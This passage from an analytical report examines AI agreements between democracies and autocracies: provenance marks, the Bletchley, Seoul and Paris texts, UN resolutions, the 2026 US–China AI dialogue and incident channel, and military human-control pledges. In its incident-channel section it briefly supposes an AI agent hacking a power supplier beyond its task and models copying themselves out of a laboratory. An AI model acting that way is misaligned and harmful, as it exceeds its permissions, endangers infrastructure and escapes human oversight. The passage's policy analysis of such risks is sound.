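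The two sides could agree that when police investigate a defined type of fraud, such as stealing money by impersonation, a company will say whether its system made a particular recording. The company could answer yes or no without identifying the customer. A request for the customer's name would go through ordinary channels, and the country that received it could refuse if the request was political.

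A common standard could not certify truth. Bontcheva and colleagues state that the visible label is meant to inform people that content is artificial in origin, not whether it is trustworthy. A weather service's AI-written storm warning can be accurate, while a genuine photograph with a false caption carries no AI mark. The two sides would also find it hard to agree on identifying users, since China requires companies to know who their users are and European data protection law restricts what companies may collect. They could not agree on political speech either, because any exemption for satire would protect jokes that the Chinese government forbids. A common format should also leave out China's "suspected" value, which would let one country's platforms cast doubt on footage that people then share in another.

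### Harmless format or tracing tool

Those who favour shared standards can argue that a file format is politically neutral. The Chinese mark names a company, not a person, and European companies could use the same layout while leaving out whatever their law forbids. Beijing can already identify people who use Chinese services, so it would gain little from European cooperation. If Europe refused to cooperate, Chinese apps would still spread the Chinese format wherever people use them, and Europeans would be less able to recognise what those apps produce.

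The opposite argument is that once cameras, editing programs and platforms everywhere have a field for a unique number, a government needs only one further law to make companies record who received each number. Countries with weak courts could pass that law and describe the system as an international standard. An exile who used a Chinese app to edit a video of a strike might publish it abroad without realising that the file contained a number leading back to an account at home.

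WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with people who film abuses, raised a related concern while the experts were drafting the European code. It asked that records of a file's origin contain only personal data that is strictly necessary or that the user has chosen to include, and that companies be explicitly allowed to remove such data on request. The final code discourages private information and recommends keeping any that is included separate from the AI mark, but its clause on preserving metadata lacks the explicit permission WITNESS proposed.

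A company that keeps a copy of everything its system produces can trace a file to an account without the number, so leaving the number out of a common format would not protect people where the law requires such records. But the number makes the search quick and easy, and it still works after small edits that would stop a simple comparison of files from finding a match. The danger comes mostly from domestic laws on logs and registration. A technical standard does not create or repeal these laws, but one that required the number would make them more effective.

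This favours a narrow standard that makes the note about AI origin compulsory, keeps any item or platform number optional, and lets users see and delete those numbers. It also matters where detectors run, because a European who checks a video on a Chinese company's server tells that company what they are looking at, and the same is true of a Chinese user and an American server. In its guidelines, the Commission already prefers detectors that run on the user's own device. China could accept these terms and still require the numbers at home. If it insisted that foreign companies include them too, that would be good evidence that it wanted the standard for tracing.

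## What states have agreed on AI since 2023

Since 2023, autocracies and democracies have agreed on a series of declarations, resolutions and understandings between leaders about AI. Every one that both the United States and China have accepted is voluntary, so these texts are weak evidence of how either government will behave, but better evidence of which fears about AI the two will admit to each other.

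### Declarations with many signatories

In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain. The signatories included the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They warned that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or because the models did not do what people intended. They were especially worried about cyberattacks and biotechnology, and elected and unelected governments have much the same reasons to fear an engineered disease.

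The signatories also wrote that advanced AI may amplify disinformation, which their laws treat very differently. The declaration does not define disinformation or oblige anyone to act on it.

Later summits did not divide countries by regime either. In May 2024 ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement in Seoul about AI that might help terrorists make weapons or might evade human oversight. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed. China did not, but four months later its own AI Safety Governance Framework covered similar dangers. In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement in Paris that promised to address the risks of AI to "information integrity", a phrase democracies favour. Britain and the United States refused to sign. At the summit, Vice-President Vance warned against paralysing the technology with regulation (Stan, 2026, *The US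 will ask the G20 not to build anything*).

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States proposed the resolution of 21 March, and China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. It warns that badly designed or misused AI could cause accidents, help malicious actors, invade privacy and undermine information integrity, and it encourages tools such as watermarks. China proposed the resolution of 1 July, which the United States supported. It calls on countries to help poorer ones get AI skills and equipment, which reflects a fear of being left behind. Each power accepted wording that the other might later quote against it. The American text says that people's rights apply to AI as they do elsewhere, and the Chinese text asks for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, which Beijing can cite against American export controls on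 chips.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that deals directly with harms to democracy, has a narrower membership. It opened for signature in September 2024. Parties must take steps to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of the courts. The EU, Britain, Israel and the United States, then under President Biden, signed on the first day. China did not, and Russia had lost its membership of the Council in 2022. States may be more willing to make binding promises about democracy to other states that claim to practise it, but China's absence is weak evidence of this because the Council is a European body.

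### Human control of nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, probably meaning surveillance and disinformation. The Chinese objected to export controls on chips. The United States had raised some of the harms that democracies fear directly with China, an autocracy, and obtained no agreement about them. But the two sides agreed on nothing else that day either, not even a joint statement.

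Six months later Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. It reflects a fear of a war that neither leader chose, which would be as disastrous for a party leader as for a president.

The American and Chinese promise to keep humans in control of nuclear strikes required little change from either side. The United States had already made human control its policy in 2022, and a ruler who guards his power as closely as Xi does is unlikely to let software decide on a strike. The promise reassured each government that the other would launch its missiles only on a person's order, though neither can check this from outside.

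### Three meetings in 2026

President Trump's return to office in 2025 nearly halted the talks, and for more than a year the two governments argued mainly about chips. They discussed AI again in 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. The table shows how each side described the results.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No formal announcement at first; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on best practices | The leaders agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between governments |
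| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | A dialogue on AI and a channel for "AI-related incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November | No major military operation without human involvement, according to Bessent | Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |

Trump sounded doubtful about the Beijing discussion. He told Fox News that because the two countries were competing, "it is a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails'". Bessent was keener, and told CNBC that the aim was to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors.

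China may have wanted the same talks for a different reason. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026), a forum of specialists, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute links China's sudden interest in talks to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to a limited group because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Chinese officials at first suspected hype, or a pretext for shutting China out. They later worried that American firms would have such tools while Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems were vulnerable to them.

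If Lee is right, Washington feared that its models would reach criminals, and Beijing feared that they would stay in American hands. Both fears are reasons to talk about cyberattacks, so the dialogue is an example of governments accepting one arrangement for different reasons. But the fears differ because of who has the better models, not because of regime type.

In September the two governments gave the dialogue different names. The White House announced it in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet on the state visit. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the fact sheet recorded that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. But Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026),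 a bulletin from China's state news agency on the same day, used "artificial intelligence" throughout. The name hardly matters, but because the two accounts differ even on this, outsiders should be careful with either side's account of anything harder to check.

The two September accounts did match in substance. Both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, a channel for incidents and a further exchange in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

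### What counts as an incident

The channel is the most practical of the 2026 agreements, but nobody has publicly explained how it will work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it and what each side would have to tell the other.

Suppose an AI agent made by a company in Shanghai breaks into the computers of an American electricity supplier while trying to complete another task. Officials in Washington cannot tell at first whether the break-in was the work of the Chinese military, a criminal, or an accident. A quick message from Beijing could prevent a dangerous mistake. But Beijing could send one only if the company had told it about the break-in, and would do so only if it expected that an honest report would not bring sanctions on the company. If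 the agent belonged to a secret military project, a report would also reveal the project. Each government therefore wants the other to report everything but has reasons to report less itself.

Because the word "incident" is vague, the channel could also revive the dispute about speech. If AI-written calls for protest spread through Chinese cities, Beijing could describe them as an AI incident and ask Washington to help stop them. American officials would see the messages as lawful speech, at least if Americans had produced them. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that before the September meeting the United States had proposed limiting alerts to incidents that threaten national security. This limit would not exclude the protest messages, because Chinese law treats the Party's hold on power as the basis of national security. It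 would work better for the two governments to list examples, which could include intrusions into power grids, models that copy themselves out of a laboratory, and attempts to build a pathogen, and to leave out anything that consists only of words.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices in their talks for testing advanced models before release, to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Companies could exchange test methods without revealing their models, though sharing a good test for dangerous hacking skills also shows a rival which skills to look for.

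### A human being involved

The understanding on military AI rests almost entirely on Bessent's interview of 20 November. He described it in three ways, all of which AsiaOne quotes:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

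The first description would cover a single drone choosing a target. The other two cover only major actions, and would leave armies free to automate the drone, the gun that shoots it down and perhaps much of what happens after an operation begins. None of the three makes clear what the person has to do. An officer is "involved" whether they approve a list of a thousand targets in one minute or examine each target for an hour.

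Beijing's version is different. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's remark about human control of AI but does not mention armed forces in that context or say that Trump agreed. These omissions are not a denial, since Xi's general principle would cover military AI and a government may leave a point out of its readout because officials have not finished the wording. Still, the Shenzhen understanding is less firmly established than the one in Lima, where both governments published the same sentence about nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported nine days after the Shenzhen meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

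Trump and Xi also met President Putin in Shenzhen that day. The three leaders issued a joint declaration committing them to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to EconoTimes' *Xi, Putin and Trump Hold First Trilateral Summit, Issue Peace Declaration* (2026). None of the declaration's four points concerned AI, though Putin said Russia was ready to cooperate on governing it. Russia has a very large nuclear arsenal, so a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons is weaker if Russia doesn't join it.

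### Rules that Washington refuses

On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies that AI had "some bad elements", which called for careful management, but that he would not allow anyone to control or stifle it. Reports differ on the word he used for the regulation he opposed. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) says he opposed any form of "robust regulation", while Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) says he opposed "globalist regulation". "Robust" would mean he was rejecting strict rules of any kind, including American ones, while "globalist" would mean he was rejecting only rules made by international bodies. Anadolu's version fits better with his officials' statements. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science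 and technology policy, welcomed the dialogue with China but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance".

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. Bessent saw no contradiction between competing over chips and agreeing on military AI, and said a technological lead was America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

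G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami in mid-December 2026. The United States, the host, has asked members not to create any new institutions for governing AI. Canada has signalled that it will argue for balancing innovation with public safety. Stan points out that the G20 cannot compel anybody, but that national governments cite its wording when they act at home. Trump and Xi expect to meet there for the fourth time in 2026.

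### The Paris Call and the Geneva talks

Governments that wanted more than a dialogue have gone ahead without the two leading powers, the United States and China. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign either.

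Beijing and Washington have both acknowledged the fears in the Paris Call, and its alerts resemble their own planned channel. Sharing these fears was not enough for both to sign. They have more to lose from outside testing because their companies have the models that outsiders would test.

States are similarly divided over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decisions. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussions at UN meetings in Geneva, governments agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to produce a text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) explains that governments left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

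Regime type does not explain why Washington and Moscow take similar positions on this. Both have large armies that expect to use such weapons. The decision came two days after the Shenzhen meeting, and the talks should soon test the understanding reached there. If both governments really want a person involved in every major military action, they can propose that wording in Geneva, where other states will ask what "involved" and "major" mean.

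### Which fears the texts answer

The table sorts the texts that both Washington and Beijing accepted, with the caution that only Bessent's account places the last one here.

| Text | Main fears | Harms on which regimes differ |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Misuse in cyberattacks and biotechnology; loss of control | Disinformation, undefined |
| American-led UN resolution, 2024 | Accidents; malicious use; discrimination | Information integrity, privacy and human rights, in general terms |
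| Chinese-led UN resolution, 2024 | Being left behind | Not its subject |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Nuclear war that no leader chose | None |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Cyberattacks; models in the hands of criminals; misunderstanding | None, unless "incident" covers speech |
| Understanding on military AI, 2026 | War that no leader chose | None |

Bilateral agreements between the United States and China cover war, accidents and crime, but not elections, protest or surveillance. The larger declarations mention some of the contested harms, but in words that each government can interpret in its own way. China could endorse "information integrity" in Paris because signing did not oblige it to relax its censorship.

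This fits the idea that autocracies and democracies agree where their fears overlap, but shared fears do not predict which states sign. China stayed out of the Seoul statement, and both powers stayed out of the Paris Call, although they shared the fears behind these agreements. Whatever their form of government, countries with the most advanced models or the largest armies have been the most reluctant to accept commitments that others could check.

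The omissions have another possible cause. The present American administration regards the fight against disinformation as a threat to free speech, so it did not want to raise disinformation with Xi. Its silence therefore does not show that agreement on the subject was impossible. Biden's officials apparently did raise it in May 2024, but those talks lasted one day and produced nothing on any subject, so they do not show whether agreement was possible. The negotiations over a code of conduct for information security and over the UN's cybercrime treaty are better evidence, because governments did argue about speech there, and the side that wanted to restrict it did not get its way.

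### Trade diplomacy in disguise?

A sceptic could say that fear of AI had little to do with the 2026 agreements. Both governments wanted to calm a trade war, and an AI dialogue gave them something to announce. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that Xi wanted to extend the trade truce and gain time. Bessent, who negotiated the incident channel, also negotiates on tariffs. When the two governments announced the channel in September, China also promised to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of the next two years. Even in 2024, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led Beijing's delegation, and the agencies that regulate AI had a supporting role.

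*China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) calls the result of the May meeting a "mutually useful ambiguity", in which U.S. officials promoted deals and Chinese officials promoted a doctrine. An AI dialogue suits both governments, since U.S. officials can present it as a deal and Chinese officials can present it as proof that the United States treats China as an equal.

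This explanation does not easily account for the timing or subject of the talks. The two governments had been easing their trade dispute since late 2025, but the AI dialogue resumed only after Mythos had alarmed them both. If the leaders had only wanted something pleasant to announce, farm exports would have been easier. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant, who describes agricultural trade as relatively straightforward compared with AI and chips. And if Beijing had offered AI talks in return for chips, it would have had reason to withdraw the offer when Washington tightened chip controls that same week, but Xi instead called for more coordination.

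Most likely, trade made the meetings possible and fear helped determine the topic. If so, the agreements may depend on trade even though trade did not inspire them. The pledge on commercial cyber-theft eroded once the two countries were in a trade war, and the present truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. An incident channel that kept operating after a collapse of the truce would be much better evidence of a common fear than anything the leaders have signed so far.

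### Promises too thin to test

Even if the fears are real, the agreements require almost nothing. None of the texts in the table has required the United States or China to stop an existing activity, admit an inspector or change a law. Neither country has visibly broken its promises, but governments rarely break promises that are easy to keep, so this does not show that they would keep harder ones. A government that did not believe in the danger at all could have signed most of these texts for the sake of appearances.

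That criticism is fair of the declarations but less fair of the channel and the military understanding. A channel can be useful without restraining anybody, because it lets one government explain itself before the other retaliates. Using it will be hard the first time a government has to report an embarrassing accident that the other has not yet noticed. The military understanding will be hard to keep when waiting for a human decision slows a weapon down, as it would in defending a ship against a swarm of drones. Outsiders would probably learn only much later that a government had failed to report an accident, and they might never learn that a military had failed to wait for a human decision.
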